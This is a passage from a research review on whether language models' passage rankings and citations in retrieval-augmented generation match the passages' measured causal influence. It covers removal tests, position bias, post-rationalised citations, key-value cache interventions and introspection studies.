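The researchers then had each model choose a set of useful passages and gave every set to all four models. Models often did better with a stronger model's set than with their own, though a model that could judge its own needs should have done best with its own. On 2WikiQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts, Llama answered 36.4% of questions correctly with its own set and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's. The paper describes this as a universal trend, but on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B did best with its own set, and most differences on the other datasets were under two points.

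Different models did benefit from different passages. When the researchers used the correct answers to identify the passages that helped each model, Llama scored 55.7% on 2WikiQA with its own useful passages, but only about 40% to 42% with those of the Qwen models. Part of this gap comes from the selection method, because a passage counted as useful to Llama only if it had already led Llama to the correct answer.

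Qwen3-32B's selections probably worked better because it was better at recognising passages that answer the question, which are useful to almost any reader. It had no special access to what Llama had learned. The selection prompt told the models to look for information "not part of your pre-existing knowledge", so the weaker models had the chance to use any information they had about gaps in their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly capture general usefulness.

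Comparing models of different sizes offers some further support. Qwen3-32B reads better than the 8B and 14B versions, but it scored 50.8 for identifying the passages useful to itself, while they scored 54.0 and 54.1 for theirs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model with more knowledge has fewer useful passages to find. A weaker model may also detect some of the gaps in its knowledge but lose the benefit by misreading passages. Separating this ability from reading skill would require models that read equally well but have different knowledge.

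Even a perfect score on SpecUBench would not make a ranking faithful, because the benchmark measures utility, not influence.

### Citations tested by removal

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combined citations with leave-one-out tests. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 7,405 HotpotQA questions from ten passages each, citing at most two. The answers were correct 53.53% of the time, and the citations scored 71.55% for agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked. Neither figure measures influence, because the researchers switched off the leave-one-out tests for the full run to save computation.

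Faizan and Alharthi describe the removal results for one question, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly said yes and cited both marked passages. They then removed each of the ten passages in turn. One cited passage counted as influential and the other as weak, while seven of the eight uncited passages counted as influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the model's answer.

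The system had no access to token probabilities, so it scored influence from the visible output:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Each change ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). A passage counts as influential if its score reaches the median of the ten passages' scores or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Unless the minimum is higher, at least five of the ten passages count as influential. The model can cite only two, so at least three influential passages go uncited even if it cites the two that mattered most.

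The scores in this case were also very close together. They averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so the lowest was at least 0.65, and the "weak" citation was weak only compared with the others. An average that high also means that the new answers shared almost no words with the original, and a change from "yes" to "both were American" would be enough to cause that. The seven uncited passages may have changed the wording without affecting the verdict.

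The measure can also miss influence that changes a word's probability but not the word itself. The case shows how citations and influence could differ, but not how often they do.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) examines systems that search step by step through a network of linked entities, such as people and places. Removing the cited entities changed many answers, so those entities did have an influence. But the systems still answered correctly in more than 30% of cases on average, using either uncited material or parametric knowledge. Uncited entities also influenced the answers, partly by guiding the search. A ranking limited to the passages in the final prompt would miss that kind of influence.

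### The nearest thing to a direct test

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the missing experiment. A model answers a HotpotQA question, then scores each paragraph in the prompt from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The researchers blank out or negate one paragraph at a time, usually in three trials, and record how often the answer changes. One could rank all the paragraphs by the model's scores and compare that ranking with one based on how often the answer changed.

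The paper's main subject is incentives, however. It asks whether honest scores earn a model the best result when researchers can check only some of the paragraphs. Its measure of accuracy is:

score = 1 − average of (stated influence − measured influence)²

This score measures the size of the errors, not whether the order is right. Suppose two of ten paragraphs each determine the answer and the other eight have no effect. A model that gives every paragraph a zero still scores 0.8, although it has not ranked them.

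Like leave-one-out, changing one paragraph at a time misses the combined effect of several paragraphs, so in the bridge example a model that reported relying on both A and B would lose points for a reasonable answer. Negating a paragraph also puts a false statement in the prompt, which may mislead the model and change its answer even if the original text contributed little.

*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compares whole rankings, using the Spearman correlation between a model's stated ranking and one based on its behaviour. But the models rank the columns of a table, which supply separate facts about a case, whereas retrieved passages often repeat, complete or contradict one another.

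Published work has not settled whether models' stated passage rankings match the passages' measured influence. No study appears to have compared full passage rankings with Shapley values, so there is no direct evidence on how models rank passages that duplicate each other or work only in combination. There also seems to be no test of whether passage rankings are less faithful when the answer is wrong, or when the model writes the ranking after the answer instead of before it.

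Computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Leave-one-out takes 5,500 runs for 500 questions with ten passages each, and Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders take at most 91,000. The experiment would also need a second model to read the question, passages and answer, and guess which passages had mattered. If its guesses matched the measured influence as well as the first model's ranking did, there would be no reason to think the ranking drew on anything an outside reader couldn't see.

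## How a model comes to give an invented ranking

A program can spot some bad rankings, such as a list that includes passage 9 when the prompt contains only five passages. Others look normal, and researchers can find them only by changing the prompt and running the model again. The table starts with the failures that are easiest to detect. A single ranking can have several of these failures.

| Failure | Likely cause | Test |
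|---|---|---|
| Passage numbers that don't exist | The model writes numbers as ordinary text | Compare the list with the numbers in the prompt |
| Repeated or missing passages | Errors build up in long lists | Count each number |
| Copying the order of the prompt | Early text gets more attention, and the best passages often came first in training | Shuffle the passages |
| Ranking by topic instead of influence | The text shows a passage's topic but not its influence | Add a passage that is on topic but has no effect |
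| A different order on each run | Random sampling, or passages that matter about equally | Repeat the same prompt |
| Post-rationalisation | The model already knew the answer | Change the fact in the passages |

### Lists that are visibly wrong

A model writes a ranking one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that each passage number appears exactly once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), an early test of GPT models as rankers of search results, found that ChatGPT repeated a passage number 14 times over 97 queries. An older model, text-davinci-003, left out 280 passages, while GPT-4 left out one.

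A model can also list items that were never in the prompt. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini reordered pages that a search had found in a maths textbook, and it occasionally listed pages the search hadn't found. Its reordering didn't help either. One retriever put the right page first 68.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.3% after GPT-4o-mini reordered the top five.

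These errors become more common as lists get longer. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B ranked images of people. Under 1% of its lists were invalid when it ranked fewer than 16 images, but the share rose steeply from 16 onwards. A follow-up prompt repaired most of the invalid lists, and at most 2.6% remained invalid. If the same holds for passages, a current model should rarely make such mistakes with five or ten of them.

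*RankLLM* (2025), a software package for ranking with language models, detects these failures by counting responses with the wrong format, repeated passages or missing ones. But some repairs hide the failures. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one that adds any missing passages to the end of the list in the retriever's original order. If a model given ten passages writes only "4, 2", the user sees a complete ranking of ten, although the model ranked just two.

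A program could prevent invalid lists by letting the model choose only from the numbers it hasn't used yet. The model would then have to rank every passage, even if it had no basis for ordering most of them.

### Copying the order of the prompt

Qiao and colleagues placed the relevant passage at each of 20 positions in the prompt and found that models trained to rank passages did worse when it came later. They suggest two causes. Language models tend to give early text more attention than its content warrants, and the relevant passages in the training data were usually near the top, so a model could learn to favour that position.

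Shuffling the passages lowered the average score of one such ranker, First, from 51.6 to 49.8 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. A version trained to correct for position dropped only from 52.4 to 52.0, which supports the idea that training contributes to the sensitivity to passage order. The corrected version did slightly worse than the others when the relevant passage was among the first few, where a preference for early passages helps.

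A model's ranking can depend on the passages' identifiers as well as their positions. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) reordered the identifiers. The average score of RankZephyr, another trained ranker, fell from 65.5 to 61.8 when they were shuffled and to 60.1 when they were reversed. The score of ListT5, which uses a different design, barely changed.

Position effects differ between models and tasks, so no single correction suits them all. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested utility judgments with the correct passage at different positions in a list of ten. GPT-3.5's selection of useful passages was worst when the correct one was in the middle, whereas Llama 2 13B's was best. Vicuna-13B did best with the correct passage in the middle when selecting a set, but with it at the beginning when ranking. Vicuna-7B ranked well when the correct passage was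 in one position and scored almost zero when it was in any other.

Those models are old, but newer ones still show a skew. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On biomedical questions with five documents each, 81.8% of citations went to the first two documents, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. This skew could be justified if the first documents were better, so a test has to shuffle them.

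*Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes a shuffling test for recommended products that would work equally well for passages. The researcher shuffles the items several times, has the model rank them each time, and compares every pair of rankings using Kendall's tau. A low average means the rankings are unstable, which could result from the model copying the prompt order or from random variation. To detect copying, the researcher can also correlate each ranking with the order of the items in its prompt. If the model isn't copying, this correlation should average about zero over many random shuffles, so a clearly positive average points to copying.

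A stated ranking that changes with the order of the passages isn't necessarily wrong, though. Moving a passage can change its real influence, as it did in the earlier tennis example. A fair test therefore has to measure influence again after each shuffle and check whether the stated ranking changes with the measured one.

### Ranking by topic

The prompt shows what each passage is about, but not how the answer would have changed without it. A model asked for the "most important" passages may therefore rank them by how closely their topics match the question. As the previous section showed, the factors a model names often differ from those that influence it.

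In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 distinguished useful passages from those that were merely on topic, but only when the prompt asked it to. The question was when the British "right to buy" housing scheme started. When asked to select relevant passages, the model chose the correct one, a passage about the policy's place in a 1974 manifesto, and a corrupted copy in which the researchers had replaced the year with "Gibraltar". It then answered 1979. When asked to select useful passages, it chose only the correct one and answered 1980.

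Style could distort a ranking too. Earlier research had found that language models rate their own writing too highly, so a model might favour passages it wrote. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using human-written passages and versions rewritten by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. When rating general quality, both models scored the rewritten versions higher. When rating how well a passage would help answer a question, GPT-3.5 no longer had a significant preference. The researchers concluded that there is no overall self-preference in RAG.

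The ratings support this conclusion for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2. Llama 2 still rated its own versions above the human ones, by 0.56 points out of 5 on Natural Questions and 0.23 on the other dataset, MS MARCO, and both differences were statistically significant. It also rated GPT-3.5's versions above the human ones, so it may have rated machine-written text higher in general.

In a second experiment, the models answered from two passages containing the same answer and reported which one they had used. Chen and colleagues again found no overall self-preference, but this result depends on the models' reports being accurate. They also found that the models favoured passages worded much like the question, which fits the idea that models rank by topic.

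A researcher could test for this by adding a passage that closely matches the question but contains no useful information. For the bridge question, the passage might be "Visitors to the town bridge often ask when it opened." If removing this passage doesn't affect the answer, but the model ranks it above passage C, the ranking reflects how closely passages match the topic more than how much they influenced the answer.

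### A different order on each run

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different rankings. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rankings vary, using survey questions instead of passages. Six models scored each question from 0 to 100 for how much it would help predict a person's answer to another survey question, and the researchers sorted the scores into a ranking. They repeated this 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models.

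They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all runs give the same order and close to 0 if the runs have nothing in common. For m rankings of n items without ties:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

To find S, one adds up each item's ranks over all the runs, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares of these differences. The mean W for the models was between 0.25 and 0.5, which the paper calls weak to moderate agreement. W also gives the average Spearman correlation between two runs:

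average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With 100 runs, these values of W correspond to average correlations of about 0.24 and 0.49, so two runs of the model would often produce noticeably different rankings.

The length of the lists may explain part of this instability. The surveys had 207 to 582 questions, and many were probably about equally useless for the prediction, so their order would be arbitrary. A ranking of ten passages might be more stable. Position in the prompt can't explain the instability, because each prompt contained only one question to score. Larger Llama models were generally more consistent, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest average agreement in its family.

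An unstable ranking is a problem when the passages' measured influences clearly differ. If passages A and B influence the answer equally, a model that ranks each first half the time is reflecting a real tie, although no single ranking shows it. Repeating an identical prompt shows how much of the variation is random, and shuffling the passages then shows how much more comes from their order in the prompt.

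### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

A simple way to see the difference between stability and accuracy is to split the score that a model gives a passage into three parts:

stated score = influence + bias + noise

Averaging n independent runs divides the variance of the noise by n but does not change the bias, which is the same in every run. In the bridge example, a model that always favours passages with dates could rank A, B, C in all 100 runs. W would then be 1, even though leave-one-out puts C first. Making the model always pick the most probable next token also gives the same ranking each time, but does not make the ranking more accurate.

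Zhang and colleagues, in their work on repeated utility judgments, describe shuffling the passages and combining the results. This can average out position bias, but it doesn't remove a preference for passages on the right topic, because that preference stays the same wherever the passage appears.

The survey experiment offers some evidence that consistent choices aren't necessarily good ones. When the models picked five questions at once instead of scoring them separately, the larger models were more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B picked its most frequent choice in 58% of runs on average. Yet predictions based on the models' choices were less accurate than those based on the questions with the strongest correlations in the survey data. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) also found, in tests on recommendations, that the consistency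 of a ranking could diverge from its effectiveness.

### Citing a passage that played no part

Post-rationalisation is the hardest failure to detect, because the top-ranked passage may fully support the answer. Suppose the generator in the bridge example had learned the date in training and gave "1931" a probability of 0.98 with no passages and 0.99 with all three. Passages A and C would still prove the answer right, but the model would almost certainly have given it without them.

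Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) looked for this behaviour in citations. Their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, is the published version of the one whose definition of faithfulness opened this report. By that definition, a correct citation is faithful only if the cited document also had a causal effect on the statement. Adding irrelevant documents therefore shouldn't change the citations, as long as the answer stays the same.

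The test used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The model answered 1,444 real questions from Natural Questions, using five documents for each. Before answering, it predicted which documents it would cite. It never cited a document number that didn't exist, but in 522 of about 1,430 cases it cited only some of the documents it had predicted.

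The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, usually about four tokens long, and added it to the end of another document. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, and the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model answered again, it cited the Nixon article along with the two original sources.

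The table shows how often this happened. It counts only the answers in which the original phrase appeared again.

| Document that received the phrase | Answers counted | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one condition, adding a phrase to a document led the model to cite it 57% of the time. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It falls to 39% when answers in which the phrase didn't reappear are included. A new citation also doesn't prove that the original ones were wrong, since the model may have used those documents and then added another that matched. Wallat and colleagues name the study's small scale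 as a limitation, as it covered one model and one dataset.

They also checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to produce the answer. Given only the altered document, the model produced the phrase again in 14–21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the documents it originally cited, so most of the altered documents were probably not real sources for the answer. In some cases the model may have produced the phrase from parametric knowledge, or the phrase may have served as a hint.

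Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found lower rates. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to replace the original citation to cite the altered document. It did so for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. These figures are for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited before, the condition that produced Wallat and colleagues' 57%. The two experiments used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

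Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same prompts without the added phrase as a control. This matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the phrase, the model cited these documents somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen documents that it already cited. With the phrase, the rates were 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without the control.

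Another possible explanation for the results is that, once the phrase is in a document, a model that cites it is simply following the instruction to cite text from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check individual cases to see how often it applied.

### Changing the fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried a more direct test. They replaced a date or number in all the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, they counted the answer as coming from parametric knowledge. The share of such answers ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the four larger models, 89–100% of these answers still had citations, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages.

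Applying the same test to a stated ranking would mean changing 1931 to another year in both A and B. If the generator still answered "1931" and ranked A first, A couldn't have supplied the year in that run. But A might have supplied it in the original run, because a model can take a date from a passage and later reject a false one that looks wrong.

The size of the change therefore matters. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6%, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The change also has to cover every copy of the fact. When Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, the rate for this model was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

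A model may follow its passages even when it can answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the statements tested, but it followed the false value in the passages for 191 of those. Testing whether a model can answer without passages is therefore a poor way to find out whether it used them.

Removing passages didn't reliably separate the two kinds of answer either. ContextCite did no better than chance at this on Qwen2.5-7B. A passage can have a low influence score because other passages repeat its evidence or because the model relied on parametric knowledge. A researcher needs to change the fact in the passages to distinguish these causes.

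Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic support checks did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from parametric knowledge picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This fits ordinary RAG but not their own test, where the edited passages contradicted such answers. A good support checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result also shows that the checkers were weak at comparing dates.

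These experiments show what models do, not what inside them causes it, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) investigates for citations.

### Citing while answering or afterwards

Some systems write citations along with the answer, while others add them afterwards in a separate step. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Adding citations afterwards usually found more of the reference sources. On ALCE, a set of general questions, the most advanced method that did this found 75% of the sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cited while answering. On the fact-checking test FEVER, citing while answering was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found fewer sources.

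Human reviewers also judged how often citations were invented or pointed to sources outside the reference set. The rate was 41% for citations written with the answer and 37% for those added later. This gap is small, and timing was not the only difference between the methods. All these scores compare citations with reference sources, so they measure whether a citation is right but not whether the model used the source.

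One of the comparison methods in Yeginbergen and colleagues' study has Gemma-3-12B answer the question, then uses a search program to match the answer to sentences in the documents. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from 32 fields, this method scored 82.5 out of 100 for citing the right documents, compared with 42.2 when Gemma wrote its own citations while answering. The method with the search program scored higher even though the program only compares texts and has no information about how Gemma reached its answer.

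Wallat and colleagues call citations added in a separate search step unfaithful by design, even when they are correct. Citations that the model writes with its answer could be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be, and the same is true of rankings.

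## What inside the model produces a report about sources

When a user asks a model where its answer came from, the model could produce its reply in at least three ways. It could reread the passages and check whether they contain the answer. It could check the answer against the knowledge stored in its weights. Or it could use a trace left in its internal state by the computation that produced the answer. Only the third method would make the reply depend on how the model arrived at the answer, since the first two would produce a new judgment about the text, much like one an outside reader could make.

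Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested these possibilities. Their experiments concern source reports about a single document, not rankings.

### The key-value cache

Each layer, or stage of processing, in a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Attention heads use the keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values hold the information that those tokens pass on. The model stores both in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

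The stored numbers for a token depend on everything that came before it. The word "capital" in a question produces different numbers in the cache when it follows a sentence about France than when it follows a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore change the stored numbers while keeping the words the same.

### Changing the document after the answer

Afendulev and colleagues started from 155 candidate facts about capitals, authors, chemical symbols and the like. They used four models, OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with Qwen's extended reasoning switched off. Each model read a one-sentence document and answered a question, then reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The instructions told it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted what it knew. For the capital of France, the four kinds of document normally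 gave these results:

| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

Judging the answer alone can't explain this pattern, because "Paris" gets one report in the first row and another in the third and fourth.

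To test whether models reread the document when reporting their source, the researchers waited until the model had answered, then removed the document from the cache or replaced it with a different one. They left the stored state of the question and answer unchanged. A model that had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" might now have the sentence about Canada in its cache, but it still reported the document as its source. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a sentence that supported the answer didn't change its report either. In the main task, 0% of reports changed on any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document whenever asked. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, at least 98.4% of "document" reports stayed the same after this kind of edit.

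### Moving the stored state

Next, the researchers paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, such as the first and fourth rows above. They copied the stored state of the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the second run's document in place. Every report then switched to match the run that the state came from, in both directions and on all four models. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports matched the run that the state came from.

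For three of the four models, copying the question's state alone changed 75–100% of reports, while copying the answer's state alone changed at most 3%. The "question" part of the cache runs to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the first word of its answer, so it includes most of the computation that chooses a one-word answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that the trace forms before the model starts answering.

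The researchers then looked for the part of the state that carried the report, using only the two smaller models. They averaged the values over runs with a supporting document, subtracted the average for runs with an irrelevant one, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference:

d = average value with a supporting document − average value with an irrelevant document

edited value = original value ± α × d

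They computed a separate difference d for each layer and tested it on kinds of facts not used to compute it. With α = 3, steering flipped 98.9–100% of reports across the four kinds of document, while random directions of the same size flipped at most 1.1%. With α = 1, which matches the average natural difference, steering flipped 0–43%, depending on the model and the document. The near-perfect figure therefore comes from an edit three times the size of the average natural difference.

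A further test, which used no exaggeration, found that a small component of the stored state carried nearly the whole effect. The researchers fitted similar directions for the keys, then copied only the part of another run's keys and values that lay along the fitted directions. This changed 97.9% of reports on OLMo and 100% on Qwen. Copying everything except that part changed 1.1% and 0%.

### Evidence available or evidence used

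These results show that the report depends on state from the question-answering process, but they don't show that the report is usually true. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model's answer and source report were already the expected ones, so that they could attribute any change to their edit. Because of this filter, the 100% figure measures how well the edit worked, not how accurate the reports were, although the filter kept 92–100% of runs in most conditions. They also used only one wording of the source question.

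The trace may record that the document contained relevant evidence, rather than that the model used it. In the run where the document correctly gives Paris, leave-one-out would give the document little or no credit, because the researchers had already checked that the model answers "Paris" without help. Yet they expected the model to report "document". That report may still be correct, since the same model follows a document that gives Tokyo instead, but the run doesn't show which source supplied the answer.

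The steering experiments give some reason to think the trace is connected to use. The researchers could change the answer by applying the same value directions, with α = 2, while the model was answering. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's false value to the true one, even though the instructions favoured the document. When the instructions favoured memory, steering towards the document switched 85% and 73%. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a signal that only meant "this document is relevant" could also make a model more likely to follow the document.

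Another test kept the document the same and changed only the instructions, so that the model used the document in one run and its memory in the other. Directions from this comparison could also change reports. On Qwen, applying them to the answer's values turned every "document" report about a false document into "own knowledge", but hardly ever did the reverse. The answers differed between the two runs ("Tokyo" and "Paris"), so the directions may partly reflect the answer's wording instead of its source.

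### How a model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a supporting document and once with a distractor of similar structure. The prompt told it to cite the document only if it used information from it. They then copied the output of one internal component from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence:

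score = (preference after copying − preference with distractor) / (preference with supporting document − preference with distractor)

When they copied a component from the supporting run into the distractor run, a score of 1 meant that the component fully restored the preference for citing, and a score of 0 meant that it had no effect.

Van Dort and Heuss found that many attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) contributed to citations, with no single component in control. They call this group an "attributional ensemble". The process starts by matching names. If the document contains "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda, an early layer marks "Uganda" in the document, and the mark passes to the same word in the question. Changing the internal state at that word in the question was enough to restore or break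 citing. Components in the middle layers add further checks, and later ones, including head 13 in layer 24, raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting one middle-layer head (head 8 in layer 15) removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%. This suggests that several conditions have to hold before the model cites.

The researchers could also control the process. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citations by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious ones. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which need several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. Nearly all the answers still failed this test, though some named the right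 document in a format that the scoring didn't recognize.

Across the full set of single-document questions, amplification also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, so part of its effect was to make the model cite more readily, not necessarily more faithfully. The state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences on the citation, which would be surprising if the decision to cite depended on how the model had produced the answer. However, van Dort and Heuss didn't trace the components that produced the answer, so they couldn't check whether the answering and citing processes overlap. They also studied only one model.

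Name matching is also a simple explanation for the results in *Context or Knowledge*. In the table above, the model reports the document as its source exactly when the document mentions France. The stored trace could therefore be little more than a mark that the document and the question share a subject. The test with changed instructions is evidence that name matching isn't the full explanation, because a model in that test could be given a document about France and still report its own knowledge as the source. But it could also have relied on the instructions, or detected that its answer contradicted the document.

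In the bridge example, only passage C contains the question's phrase "the town bridge". A model that relied on this match alone would cite C and leave out passage A, which gives the year.

### From two labels to ten passages

A choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information. Ten passages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry almost 22 bits. A trace that distinguishes "document" from "own knowledge" may be far too simple to support a full ranking. The model might use the trace to pick the top passage and reread the text to rank the other nine.

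The document-swapping test could reveal such a mixture, but it is harder to run with several passages. A model reads passage 7 after passage 3, so the stored state of passage 7 contains some information about passage 3. Researchers would have to remove passage 3 and recompute every later passage, while keeping the state of the question and answer unchanged. If the ranking then changed, the model must have been rereading at least some of the passages.

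The copying test would require pairs of runs with the same question and answer but a different passage supplying the fact, such as passage 3 in one and passage 7 in the other. If the top place in the ranking followed the copied state, the trace would identify a particular passage. Testing the lower places would require runs that differ only in the measured influence of the less important passages, to check whether a passage's trace grows stronger as its influence increases.

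The runs should also include relevant passages that the model didn't use, to distinguish using a passage from having it available. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to create paired examples that force a model to answer either from the prompt or from memory. This method could be adapted here. Researchers would also have to keep the runs with wrong rankings, which Afendulev and colleagues did not. If the stored state contained the right order even when the model wrote the wrong one, the error would arise when the model turned that state into words. Rewording the prompt couldn't recover the right order from the trace if the state didn't contain it.

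### Finding sources without asking the model

Internal computations can also reveal sources without any report from the model. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE that does this in two steps. First, it finds the words in the answer that depend on the passages. For each answer token i, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the passages:

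mᵢ = KL(probabilities with passages ‖ probabilities without passages)

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. In "The bridge opened in 1931", the score would probably be high only for the year.

The second step traces each high-scoring token y back to the passages. MIRAGE finds the token y* that the model would have preferred without them, perhaps "1950", and calculates how sensitive the gap between the two is to each passage token j:

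aⱼ = size of the gradient of [p(y) − p(y*)] with respect to token j

The gradient measures how fast the gap would change if the numbers representing token j changed slightly. MIRAGE then cites the passages that contain the highest-scoring tokens. Adding up the scores in each passage could also rank the passages, although Qi and colleagues produced only citations.

On 1,144 answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 79–87% of the time on average, depending on its settings. A separate 11-billion-parameter model, which used machine translation to help check whether passages supported the answers, reached 84%. The annotators also judged support, so these figures don't measure how much the passages influenced the answers.

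Sun, Atanasova and colleagues tested four other methods more strictly in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). They designed the prompts so that they knew which document had supplied the answer. A widely used gradient method was of little value. All four methods became less accurate as the text got longer. When there were two documents, the gradient and removal methods favoured the later one, while the two based on attention favoured the earlier one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also found that attribution methods performed near chance at distinguishing the prompt from stored knowledge when the two overlapped. Scores computed from a model's internals therefore need checking as much as the model's own reports do.

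### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that isn't open to anyone else. If a model had this kind of access to how much each passage influenced its answer, its ranking could contain information that a second model reading the same text would miss.

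*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced the usual test, in which researchers train two models on the same data about one of them. If that model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model predicts it, it may be using information that wasn't in the training data.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found such an advantage in a task close to leave-one-out. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data about Qwen and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

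Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage with nearly the same pair of models but much more varied questions. Each question asked whether a particular edit to a prompt would change an unexpected response, and most of the prompts came from real conversations. Qwen and Llama were each trained on 23,944 examples about themselves or about the other model, and the versions trained on the other model did just as well. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from Li's. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the questions are varied.

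Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment that bears directly on source reports. The original researchers had measured inside each model how strongly its parametric knowledge competed with a false statement in the prompt, and sorted the results into three groups. The models learned from examples to predict which group a new case belonged to. A simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well. It was right 50% and 55% of the time on two sets of labels, compared with 46% and 54% for Llama 3 70B. The classifier had no access to the model's later computations, so success at this task doesn't require such access. The models might still have introspected on their internal states, but the experiment can't show that they did.

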